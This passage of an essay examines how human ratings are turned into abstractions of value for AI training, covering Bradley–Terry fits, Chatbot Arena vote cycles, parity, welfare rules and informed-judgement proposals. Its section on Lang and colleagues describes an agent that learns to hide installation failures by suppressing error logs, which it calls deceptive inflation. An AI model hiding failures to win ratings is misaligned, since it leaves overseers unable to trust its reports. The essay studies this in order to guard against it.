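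This limits what pooling many ratings can achieve. Suppose there is no default, attention $\beta$ is known, and a researcher wants to know whether A is better than B by $\delta$ or worse by $\delta$. By Xing's lower bound, keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least about $3.24/(\beta\delta)^2$ ratings. A gap of 2 that raters see with attention 0.05 therefore needs at least about 324 ratings, as does a gap of 0.1 that they see with attention 1. Researchers rarely know the level of attention. Without knowing it, they may still be able to establish which outcome is better if they collect enough ratings, but they cannot distinguish a trivial difference from a serious one that raters barely noticed.

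### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Uneven attention can also distort the scores that researchers fit to choices. Xing gives an example with outcomes A, B and C, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. With one choice of attention levels, the numbers are:

| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Observed choice rate | Rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
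| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority picks the better outcome in every pair, yet the fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A. No scores can match these choices exactly, because the model requires the log odds of A over C to equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. That sum is 2.4, but the log odds of A over C are 0.4. In general, scores can match the choices exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

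A researcher who fits the model anyway gets a compromise. When the log odds are small and every pair is equally common, the fit is close to least squares. Write $\varepsilon$ for the log odds of A over B, so that the log odds of B over C are $5\varepsilon$, and set C's score to zero. The scores of A and B then minimise

$$(r_A - r_B - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_A - \varepsilon)^2 + (r_B - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

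Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon$, so $r_A = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $r_B = 10\varepsilon/3$. For the choice rates in the table, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.4, the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry model ranks outcomes by their total number of wins when every pair is equally common. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times (60 against B and 60 against C), and B wins 128 times (40 against A and 88 against C). B ranks above A because raters can easily see its advantage over C.

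A small change to the example would merge A and B. If raters chose B over C only 80% of the time, A and B would each win 120 times and get the same score. An abstraction that keeps only the score would put them in one class, although A is better and most raters prefer it.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for the same kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The public dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped the 31% that were ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs, covering 32 models.

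The log odds for these pairs are the sum of a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that no scores can reproduce. The remainder accounted for 4.2% of the total sum of squares. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated the votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore does not fully explain the votes, but the misfit is small, at roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after a correction for noise.

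The test is weaker evidence about attention. The votes come from many prompts and many voters, and pooling them can produce cycles by itself, as it did for the diner whose ranking changed from day to day. The result also depends on which pairs of models the website showed. Xing calls the result consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it. When ties count as half a win for each side, the evidence weakens to p = 0.06, and it is no longer significant if the analysis also includes pairs with few votes. Xing's explanation is that the many ties dilute the signal. But ties are the votes that matter most for merging, and the test either drops them or splits them evenly between the two models.

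Consistent votes would not have been reassuring either. If voters like long answers, their bias adds a fixed amount to the score of every model that writes them. This produces no cycles, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the biased votes perfectly. A defect nobody notices, such as the lead in c\*, also produces no cycles.

### What response times add

Other measurements might separate attention from value even if choices cannot. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known, and it ranged from 0 to 3 steps in either direction.

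Participants differed greatly in how strongly the gap affected their choices. The log odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 per step for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive. With a gap of one step, the first would therefore choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. A researcher who assumed they were equally sensitive would infer a gap six times as large from the second person's choices. The increase per step reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention, as Xing notes.

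Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of this gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. They also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of real difference, though people may also look longer at a bar because they already favour it.

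Xing suggests that annotation companies record response times to help separate near-ties from large gaps that raters failed to notice. When answers split evenly, quick ones may mean that raters did not look hard, and slow ones may mean that they looked and found little. But both bars were in plain view in this experiment, so it did not test hidden differences. A drinker would presumably take as long to choose between c and c\* as between two identical cups, so response times would not reveal the lead.

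### The small-improvement test

A rater who sees everything relevant may still be unable to rank two outcomes. A drinker may know exactly how a coffee and a tea taste and still prefer neither. Philosophers test whether such options are equally good by slightly improving one. If the coffee and the tea were equally good, any improvement to the coffee would make it better than the tea. So if the drinker prefers the improved coffee to the original but still cannot choose between the improved coffee and the tea, the original coffee and the tea were not equally good.

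A sensory threshold can produce the same result. In the five-cup example, the drinker notices a difference only if it exceeds 1. Cup a has value 0, cup c has 0.8 and cup d has 1.2, so the drinker ties a with c, prefers d to a, and still ties d with c. Replacing a with d is a noticeable improvement that does not break the tie, even though all three cups lie on a single scale. The test shows that a and c are not exactly equal, but it does not show that they are hard to compare for any reason beyond the threshold.

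The semiorder axioms suggest a stricter test that uses two noticeable improvements in a row. For example, the drinker might noticeably prefer another coffee f, with value 2.4, to d, while the tea ties with a, d and f. With a threshold of 1, the tea would need a value of at most 1 to tie with a and at least 1.4 to tie with f. No number meets both conditions, so the tea does not fit on the coffee scale.

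This still doesn't prove that the values cannot be compared. The drinker may judge differences between two coffees more finely than differences between a coffee and a tea, in which case a wider threshold for mixed pairs would explain all three ties. Merging is a mistake under either explanation, because putting the tea in the same class as both a and f would put a and f in the same class too, and the drinker can easily tell that f is better.

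### Chang's notion of parity

The coffee and the tea may be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". In *Human in the Loop!*, she explains that two options are on a par when they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, and they differ in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Her examples include becoming a physician or an architect, and living in the country or the city. She calls these hard choices and distinguishes them from choices between options that cannot be compared at all.

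Parity, like a direct tie, is not transitive. A career in medicine may be on a par with one in architecture both before and after a small rise in the physician's salary, but the medical career is better with the rise than without it. An abstraction therefore cannot use "on a par" to form equivalence classes.

Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She argues that when options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, the relation between them doesn't rule out flipping a coin, but that in a hard choice flipping a coin is never permissible. Her claim seems too permissive about uncertainty. If someone doesn't know which of two cups contains lead and a test is cheap, flipping a coin would be reckless.

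Chang leads an Oxford project trying to put the idea into practice. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would flag two differently qualified candidates as a hard choice. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most in that case, and its decision would change how the system ranks later candidates. The project lasts one year and uses simplified models, so it is more a test of whether the approach is workable than evidence that it improves decisions.

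A flag of this kind needs to distinguish parity from a hidden difference, because they require different remedies. A committee that has read everything relevant about two candidates can settle a hard choice by deciding what it values. But if one candidate has a forged degree that nobody has checked, deciding to value creativity more will not reveal the forgery.

### Ranking only where choices agree

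The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, leave some pairs unranked without any theory of why people find them difficult. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses each, the two stay unranked, and they propose to accept the remaining ambiguity.

They apply the rule across choices made in different circumstances, such as a different order of options or a number mentioned beforehand. For example, a drinker might take whichever cup comes first unless the difference is large. The drinker chooses b over c when b comes first and c over b when c comes first, so the rule leaves b and c unranked. The drinker chooses e over a in either order, so the rule ranks e higher. In Xing's terms, varying the order exposes a default. A default present in every comparison, such as a liking for confident answers,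 creates no conflict, so the rule treats it as a preference.

The rule cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. A person choosing from all three could not choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. They have to choose something, so at least one of the rankings must be false. Observing choices from larger sets can therefore resolve a cycle that appears in pairs. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are on offer. Since the person has now chosen a with c available, the rule no longer ranks c above a, but it still ranks a above b and b above c.

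An option can remain acceptable even if the person never picks it from the set on offer. In another of their examples, a shopper chooses strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when offered thirty flavours. The shopper may really want nothing, or may want strawberry but feel overwhelmed by the display. The choices fit both readings, so the rule keeps both strawberry and buying nothing as acceptable options.

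The rule takes as given what a person would choose in each situation, but real raters make mistakes. Suppose 100 raters compare two outcomes, and each has a 1% chance of picking the clearly worse one by accident. The chance that nobody slips is only 37%, and a single slip leaves the pair unranked. If "never" is taken literally, collecting more data makes the ranking less complete. Researchers could ignore conflicts below some rate, but they would have to choose that rate, just as they must when they turn choice rates into a semiorder.

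### An abstraction that stores "unresolved"

Suppose a café serves four coffees, a, d, d′ and d\*, and a tea, t. The drinker prefers d to a. Coffee d′ comes from the same pot as d. Coffee d\* comes from a different supplier and tastes exactly like d, but contains lead that nobody knows about. The drinker cannot rank the tea against any of the coffees.

| Pair | Result of tasting | What the abstraction stores | After a lab report |
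|---|---|---|---|
| d and d′ | tie | equal, so merged | equal |
| d and a | d preferred | d better | d better |
| d\* and a | d\* preferred | d\* better | a better |
| d and d\* | tie | unresolved | d better |
| t and a | no preference | unresolved | unresolved |
| t and d | no preference | unresolved | unresolved |
| t and d\* | no preference | unresolved | t better |

The abstraction merges d and d′ because they come from the same pot, which is evidence of equality that does not depend on taste. The comparison-profile rule would have added d\* to that class, leaving nobody a reason to test d\* separately. Because d is better than a, the café can remove a from the menu before any testing. It can then choose among d, d\* and the tea, or find out more.

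The lab report settles every comparison with d\*, but it does not help the drinker choose between d and the tea. It also reverses the ranking of d\* over a, which the abstraction had stored as settled. Leaving ties unmerged gives no protection when the difference people can taste favours the outcome with the hidden defect.

Such a table is easier to build if raters can say why they did not choose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of short routes in a delivery game and let them choose a route or answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers coded "same" as half a preference for each route and excluded the "can't tell" answers, though they note that these might contain usable information. An abstraction that leaves pairs unresolved would store the two answers differently. But "same" is weak evidence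 of equal value when the rater has not seen everything relevant, and the drinker would answer "same" about d and d\*.

The café also needs a rule for acting on unresolved pairs. Suppose it will swap any drink for another unless the new one is worse. It could replace d with the tea, since that pair is unresolved, later replace the tea with coffee a for the same reason, and end up serving a worse coffee than it started with. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this loss cannot happen to a planner who swaps only when the choices show that the new option is at least as good. An unresolved pair does not meet that standard, so the planner keeps whatever is already in place. Under this rule, the café would serve d\* indefinitely if it started with d\*.

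### Does this leave too many decisions open?

The main objection is that a record full of unresolved pairs gives too little guidance. If Luce's drinker notices only differences of more than one cube of sugar, 35,050 of the 80,200 pairs of cups (44%) are direct ties. The drinker finds no cup noticeably better than any of the 101 least sweet, so their preferences cannot narrow the choice further. This happens even though the cups differ in only one quality and there is no disagreement between people.

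Bernheim and Rangel give a strong defence of their rule by proving that it ranks more pairs than any other rule that never overrules a choice. Anyone who wants to rank more pairs must therefore call some choice the person made a mistake, and should explain why. Their framework allows this by letting an analyst exclude choices that people made while confused or manipulated. They also show that the rule approaches the standard economic ranking as the inconsistencies in a person's choices become small. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* adds that most useful theories of behaviour assume a good deal of coherence, so the rule should still rank many options. That is plausible for a shopper with a few known biases, but less so for thousands of raters with different values.

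Handing unresolved pairs to people does not always work. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that keeping a human in the loop is insufficient in many of the environments where AI agents make decisions. Wang also argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options, which lack a common measure of value. Such an agent can list the options that no alternative beats on every objective, but the list will include easy choices as well as hard ones. For example, if one job pays a dollar a year less than another but halves the commute, neither is better on both objectives, so both stay on the list, yet hardly anyone would hesitate to take the job with the shorter commute.

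A more practical reply is to focus on pairs where a mistake would be harmful. Treating neighbouring cups in Luce's series as equal does little harm as long as someone keeps track of the total difference. Xing recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits when safety is at stake, because a hidden difference is most plausible there. This approach would leave the two medical answers unresolved and let the café merge b with c. However, it requires an estimate of how much raters could have missed, which the ratings do not provide.

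Keeping separate entries for an unresolved pair helps only if someone eventually acts on them, in this case by testing the beans or asking people who know more about them. If the café flips a coin between d and d\* every morning, its customers drink as much lead as they would if the abstraction had merged the two.

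## The case for predicting better-informed judgement

Measuring taste more finely would not help a café that flips a coin between d and d\*. It needs the opinion of a drinker who knows about the lead. The last of the four views therefore predicts how people would judge outcomes with more time, evidence or help, and merges two outcomes only if people would then judge them alike. This puts cups c and c\* in different classes but keeps two cups from the same pot together. The view's supporters have to decide how much better informed the judge should be, and then find out what such a judge would say.

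### Worlds that look alike in pictures

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. One world has a genocide quietly taking place in an obscure country, and another has none. He probably wouldn't notice the genocide from the pictures, so he would rate the two worlds about the same, even though he would prefer the one without it. An abstraction that predicts his ratings would put both worlds in one class. If a picture did show a mass grave, perhaps from a news broadcast, he would rank that world low, and the AI might learn that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

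Wentworth's explanation is that people's values concern the state of the world, while their ratings depend on their evidence about it. For example, he wants people he will never meet to be happy, not just to look happy to him. Happiness is a latent variable, meaning an observer has to infer it. Trees and cars are latent variables too, since only light reaches the eye. If a rater makes the same estimates of these variables in two worlds, both worlds get the same rating, even if the variables actually differ.

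He also considers asking people to rank the AI's possible actions, so that the choice of pictures cannot mislead them. This works only if people can foresee what each action would lead to, and sometimes they lack even the concepts they would need. A premodern thinker, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering and could not have given a useful opinion about it.

### What ratings leave undetermined

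Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into mathematics for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater sees an observation $o$, which may fit several detailed outcomes. Let $B(s \mid o)$ be the probability that the rater gives to outcome $s$ after seeing $o$, and let $G(s)$ be how good $s$ really is by the rater's own values. The rater judges an observation by its expected value,

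$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s),$$

and chooses between observations as in the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected values as the scores.

The operator $B$ takes a list of values, one for each outcome, and returns a list of expected values, one for each observation. Its kernel is the set of lists that it turns into all zeros. Adding a list from the kernel to $G$ changes no expected value and therefore no choice.

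For example, let a drinker believe that 1% of cups that taste like c contain lead. The following three people have very different values:

| Person | Value of a clean cup | Value of a leaded cup | Expected value of a cup that tastes like c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates lead | 10 | −90 | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9 |
| Doesn't mind lead | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Loves lead | 8 | 108 | 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 108 = 9 |

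All three choose the cup that tastes like c with the same probability when the alternative is a bitter cup worth 5. Subtracting 1 from the clean cup's value and adding 99 to the leaded cup's turns each row into the next. This change is in the kernel because the drinker thinks a clean cup is 99 times as likely as a leaded one. If the drinker has never thought of lead, $B$ gives the leaded cup a probability of zero, so its value can be anything.

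Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons leave this ambiguity, along with a constant that one can add to every value without affecting any decision. They treat each outcome as a sequence of states and assume that its value is the sum of the rewards for those states. Only the part of the kernel that fits this assumption contributes to the ambiguity. In one of their examples no such part exists, so the choices determine every value except for that constant.

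In another example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the instruction, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors can fit every choice the rater makes, and an agent that learns from it has a reason to hide its failures.

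Telling the learning algorithm what raters believe can still help. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of these installation tasks, and standard training never found the best policy. Training with accurate information about the raters' beliefs found it in three of the four, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the idea more practical. People do not hold beliefs about every detail of an outcome, so the model describes which features they think are present. One example describes computer code by four features: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater gives 5 points for validity and takes off 10 for a vulnerability. If the rater misses a vulnerability in a valid block of code, the block gets 5 instead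 of −5. If the rater notices no vulnerabilities in any other block either, the ratings are compatible with any opinion about vulnerabilities, even liking them.

Adding one block with a vulnerability that the rater notices resolves this. The rater gives it −5, which shows that a vulnerability lowers the score by 10 points. A researcher who knows about the missed vulnerability can now correct the first score from 5 to −5, even though the rater still believes that the block is safe. Similarly, an owner who knows that c\* contains lead could use a drinker's rating of a cup labelled "contains lead" to work out what that drinker would think of c\* if they knew.

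This result is important for predicting informed judgement because it means that raters do not always have to look again. But somebody has to know about the vulnerability and know that the rater missed it. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply both kinds of knowledge. The model of the rater can be inexact, as long as it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

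### Selection inside a merged class

An abstraction gives no reason to choose one member of a class over another, so the choice depends on something else. If the choice is random, merging does limited harm. For example, suppose a café can buy beans from 1,000 suppliers whose coffee tastes the same, 10 of whom sell beans containing lead. A random choice gives the café leaded beans 1% of the time. But a purchasing system that also saves money will pick the cheapest beans. If those contain lead, perhaps because their suppliers skip safety tests, the system will pick leaded beans every time.

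The leaded beans do not all have to be cheap for this to happen. Let the safe suppliers charge anything from $10 to $11 a kilo, with every price in that range equally likely, and the others anything from $9.90 to $10.90. The leaded beans are only 10 cents cheaper on average. Each leaded supplier has a 10% chance of charging less than $10, which undercuts every safe supplier. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

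$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

With 10,000 suppliers, 100 of them selling leaded beans, it is above 99.99%. The share of bad suppliers has not changed, but a wider search is more likely to find one.

A rater who presses the wrong button 1% of the time does much less damage, because those errors average out and are unrelated to price. Saving money, by contrast, makes the error from merging c with c\* more likely to matter. Any other goal that decides between members of a class, such as speed or profit, can have the same effect. Lang and colleagues point to related work from 2020, in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed what happens when an AI pursues a proxy reward that omits some attributes people value.

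Selection also affects which outcomes are worth inspecting. If the café tests 100 of the 1,000 suppliers at random, it has a 35% chance of missing all ten that sell leaded beans. It could instead run one test, on the supplier it is about to buy from, and test the next cheapest if that supplier fails.

Training on ratings can also move a bad outcome into a class that people like better. When a software installation fails, the log shows an error message and the rater marks the agent down. If the agent suppresses the message, the log is empty, and the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the empty log to the visible error, and so reward the agent for hiding the failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault, overjustification, is making the outcome worse in order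 to reassure the rater, for example by filling the log with details that the user would rather not see. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the outcome fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that only looks best must have at least one of these faults when compared with a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

### From a lab kit to extrapolated volition

The table below compares five judges. Each is choosing between cup c and four other cups that taste the same. One of the four contains lead. Another comes from a farm that public records show uses forced labour. A third would slowly spoil the drinker's sleep, which they would mind only if they knew what it was like to sleep well. The fourth comes from a farm whose pesticide kills bees. The drinker doesn't care about this now but would after years of thought.

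| Judge | Cups this judge separates from c |
|---|---|
| Drinker who only tastes | none |
| Drinker with a lab kit | lead |
| Drinker with a lab kit and a critic who has read the records | lead, forced labour |
| Fully informed drinker with the same concerns as now | lead, forced labour, sleep |
| Fully informed drinker who has also reconsidered those concerns | all four |

The most modest proposal is to give the same raters more time or better tools. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive evaluations, in which people see everything, with many cheap ones. The abstraction would then have to predict the expensive evaluations, which changes both the ratings and the data it needs. For example, if a drinker can use a lab kit to detect lead in a cup, no model can predict that drinker's verdict from a description of the cup that omits the lead.

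A critic helps when the rater could understand a problem but doesn't know to look for it. In Wentworth's example, one sentence about the genocide would be enough. The critic could be another person or an AI, and Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the AI system they are judging. The system may have information about the hidden errors, but getting it to report them in terms people understand is an unsolved problem. A critic also influences the classes by choosing what to mention. For example, a critic paid by the farm might mention the lead and leave out the forced labour.

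Philosophers have long considered the more ambitious idea of a judge who knows everything relevant. Norlin (1995) describes full-information accounts, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the various ways her life might go. She would have to grasp these imaginatively as well as intellectually. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, which Shemmer (2011) examines closely in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, a person's good depends on what her informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual situation. For example, someone who knows every language has no use for a phrasebook, but would want her ordinary self to pack one.

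In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a future AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict or where it cannot predict them. Under this proposal, the bees get their own class if the drinker wants to be kinder and a kinder person would care about them.

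### Taking the classes from the world

All of these proposals get their classes from judgements. It may instead be possible to find the classes in the structure of the world, and to use ratings only to decide how good each class is. The natural latents of Wentworth and Lorell suggest how to do this. Take two separate parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

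- **Mediation:** once you know $\Lambda$, learning about $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas that has settled in a container comes close to meeting both. You can estimate the temperature from any small region of the gas. Once you know the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region give you almost no information about those in another region some distance away. An abstraction could therefore put all detailed states with the same temperature in one class.

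Lead in a well-mixed reservoir is similar. You can measure the concentration from a bottle filled at either the north end or the south end, and once you know it, the positions of the lead atoms in one bottle don't help you predict anything about the other. So the concentration is approximately a natural latent. An abstraction that uses it will separate safe water from contaminated water even if no taster ever notices a difference.

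These classes also carry over between different models of the world. Say Alice uses a natural latent, and Bob explains the same two bottles with some other variable that satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be computed from either bottle, so it is information the bottles share. The bottles are independent given Bob's variable, so his variable must contain everything they share. Bob can therefore compute Alice's latent from his own variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that only natural latents guarantee this, because Bob could use the full contents of either bottle as his variable, and Alice's latent would then have to be computable from that bottle alone.

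This works only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the bottles. If they do, it avoids the arbitrary choice among maps that de Blanc's agent faced when its corridor turned out to have five cells.

The theorem also covers cases that fit its conditions only approximately, as most real cases do. In one example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two results usually match. Seeing one batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won in the other, where one bit would mean having no idea. It follows that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side.

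But natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that two parts of the world each determine and that accounts for everything they have in common. A private grief may not leave traces in two separate places, but people still care about it. Categories that depend on use may also lack natural latents. Chairs vary a great deal physically and may have in common only that one person can sit on them. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the literature for offering too few worked examples and for being vague about how the mathematics applies to them.

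Some things people value do not exist. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. No structure in the world corresponds to a ghost, so there are no classes to find. A fully informed person would not believe in ghosts, but we still wouldn't know what should replace ghosts in that person's values.

Even when the classes exist, people still have to value them, which requires knowing what they are. Natural latents therefore don't replace informed judgement, but they could greatly reduce the work involved, because people would have to consider each concentration of lead only once instead of every bottle of water.

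### Could one person be fully informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, agrees that satisfying misinformed preferences may do people no good, but argues that appealing to fully informed preferences is unworkable. One of his reasons, quoted in Murphy (1999), is that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, people enjoy a first trip abroad partly because it is new to them. Nothing is new to a judge who already knows what every possible life is like, so that judge may be a poor guide to what the trip is worth.

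Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the ideal of a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could survey all her possible lives at once. It isn't clear that one mind could hold them all. Knowing what prayer is like for somebody who has never doubted seems to require never having doubted, and a judge who knows what it is like to lose her faith has doubted. Even if the judge could learn about the lives one after another, her verdict might depend on whether she learned about monastic life first or last. There would then be no single informed judgement for an abstraction to predict.

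These objections weaken the ambitious proposals more than the modest ones. A drinker needs only one extra fact from a lab report, and can understand it without living anyone else's life. The same is true for someone judging a wrong dose or a weak bridge. The objections apply much more strongly to a choice between religious and secular life, and an abstraction of people's values would eventually have to cover such choices too.

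Someone who wants to keep the ambitious target could consult several informed versions of the same person. The abstraction would merge two outcomes only if all the versions valued them equally, and rank one higher only if they all preferred it. Every version would put c above c\*. If they disagreed about the monastery, that pair would stay unresolved, much as it would under Yudkowsky's proposal. This avoids picking one judge but leaves more decisions open.

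A full-information account uses informed judgement to define what is good for a person, so the definition fails if informed judgements contradict each other. An engineer can instead treat informed judgement as evidence of what is good for the person, as a doctor's opinion is evidence about an illness. Two doctors can disagree and both still be more reliable than a guess.

A separate question is why the informed person's wishes should count for the actual person. Norlin reports Rosati's argument that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that someone who had learned everything might have become a stranger to her. Beaulieu (1997) reports in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that Rosati also objects that the account identifies people with their current motivations, even though they may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu replies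 that these ideals are part of a person's motivations. Someone who wants to smoke but also wants to be a non-smoker would then bring both wishes to the informed judgement.

Shemmer argues that what a person's informed self could reasonably want them to want depends on what information that self could reliably convey to them. This favours judgements a person could reach if somebody explained the facts. A drinker can read a lab report and agree with the result, but can only take on trust the opinion of a self who has lived ten thousand lives.

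### Does looking closer create the preference?

People who examine two things at length may start to care about a difference between them only because someone asked them to look. A shopper who liked two white paints equally might insist on one of them after an hour with the samples. Putting the paints in separate classes would then record an effect of the inspection, since the shopper would otherwise have been just as happy with either.

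The way people learn the facts can also matter. Loeb (1995) considers how it bears on the idea that informed desires are better. He concludes that full-information theories fail to do justice to this idea because they approach the question causally, and that philosophers should abandon these theories. A film of an operation, for example, might put a patient off surgery through disgust alone. It would inform the patient and change what they want without necessarily improving their judgement.

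The lead in c\* is a clear case of the opposite kind, because the drinker already objects to being poisoned and only learns from the report that this cup would do it. Lang and Forré's model makes the distinction precise by representing a rater's beliefs about an outcome's features separately from how much the rater values each feature. Information that changes only the beliefs reveals a preference the rater already had. If the inspection also changes how much the rater values a feature, it has changed the rater's preferences too.

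With their model, a researcher can also test which splits follow from what people already cared about. Before the inspection, the researcher predicts the informed rating from the rater's earlier scores and the facts, as with the block of code that should get −5. If the rater then finds the vulnerability and gives the block −5, the inspection probably didn't create the objection. A score of −20 would need another explanation, such as embarrassment at having missed the problem. A change in values that fails the test isn't necessarily bad, since people can have good reasons to care about something new.

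### Judgements that nobody has made

Unlike an ordinary rating, an informed judgement may never actually be made, because the conditions for it may never occur. Critics can fairly ask how anyone would check a prediction of it. For the modest targets, researchers can create those conditions for a sample of people. A company could choose 400 drinkers at random, show them the lab report, and estimate the share who would still drink c\* to within about 5 percentage points. It could then test its predictions for other coffees in the same way.

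Nobody can do this for a person who has lived every possible life. Past behaviour is not always a substitute either, because, as Wentworth points out, a person's choices cannot show how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices never affect. Researchers would have to rely on a theory of how knowledge changes opinions, with no data from the informed state to correct it. For the easier task of inferring values from ratings, Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about what raters believe lead to only small mistakes in the inferred values, but the proof requires that the ratings leave no ambiguity.

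A possible compromise is to inform raters in stages and see whether their ratings settle. A researcher could record what raters think after a minute, after an hour, and after an hour with a critic, and extrapolate if the changes get smaller each time. This is reasonable when each stage adds a little more of the same kind of evidence, but it fails when the important fact comes from somewhere the raters have not looked. For example, a drinker's opinion of c\* could stay the same through a sip, a whole cup and a week of tasting notes, then reverse when someone tests the beans.

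## Whether people separate merged outcomes when they look closer

The choice between the four views depends partly on whether people remain indifferent between outcomes they rated equal once they look more closely. Merging those outcomes does little harm if people usually stay indifferent, but if they often come to prefer one, an abstraction built from their first ratings discards differences they care about. Researchers could test this with a fairly simple experiment, and existing studies of colour, AI answers and teaching videos each include parts of it.

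### A re-rating test

Collect pairs of outcomes that people have compared and called equal. Then have the same people compare them again with more time, evidence or help, and sort their answers into three groups:

- The rater still notices no difference.
- The rater notices a difference but has no preference.
- The rater prefers one of the outcomes.

A rater's own values give a reason to put two outcomes in separate classes only if the rater prefers one to the other. A drinker who learns that two coffees grew on opposite sides of a hill can now tell them apart but may still have no preference between them.

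*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI systems that judge answers, shows how to ask people separately whether they notice a difference and whether they care about it. Its human annotators say whether two final answers are equivalent, whether one has more complete support or more specific reasoning, and which they prefer, with a tie allowed. Two annotators labelled 50 pairs of answers to financial questions. They agreed about equivalence on all 50 pairs, and about completeness and preference on 49. People can evidently answer such questions consistently, at least when the relation between the two answers is clear.

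The experiment also needs a control group that only rates the pairs again, because noise alone can turn a tie into a preference. Suppose a drinker reports a tie whenever two cups seem to differ by less than one just noticeable difference. Under Thurstone's formula, this drinker will tie two cups from the same pot half the time. If the second tasting is independent of the first, half of those ties will become preferences even though the drinker has learned nothing. If the cups are one just noticeable difference apart, 59% of the ties will become preferences.

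With invented numbers, 400 tied pairs divided at random might give these results:

| Second answer | Rated again, nothing new | Rated again with a lab report |
|---|---|---|
| No difference noticed | 120 | 80 |
| Difference noticed, no preference | 20 | 40 |
| Preference | 60 | 80 |

Without the control group, a researcher would attribute 80 new preferences to the lab report. The control group suggests that about 60 of them would have appeared anyway. The remaining effect is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so even 400 pairs are barely enough to detect it.

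A third rating would help to tell the two kinds of preference apart. A preference that came from noise will often disappear or reverse, while one that came from learning about lead should last. The direction of the new preferences would also help, because if the outcomes are identical, noise should produce as many preferences for one as for the other.

Real ratings can be very noisy. In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared computer-made reconstructions of scientific figures. Independent annotators agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person judged. Some of that disagreement may reflect different tastes, so the re-rating test should go back to the same people.

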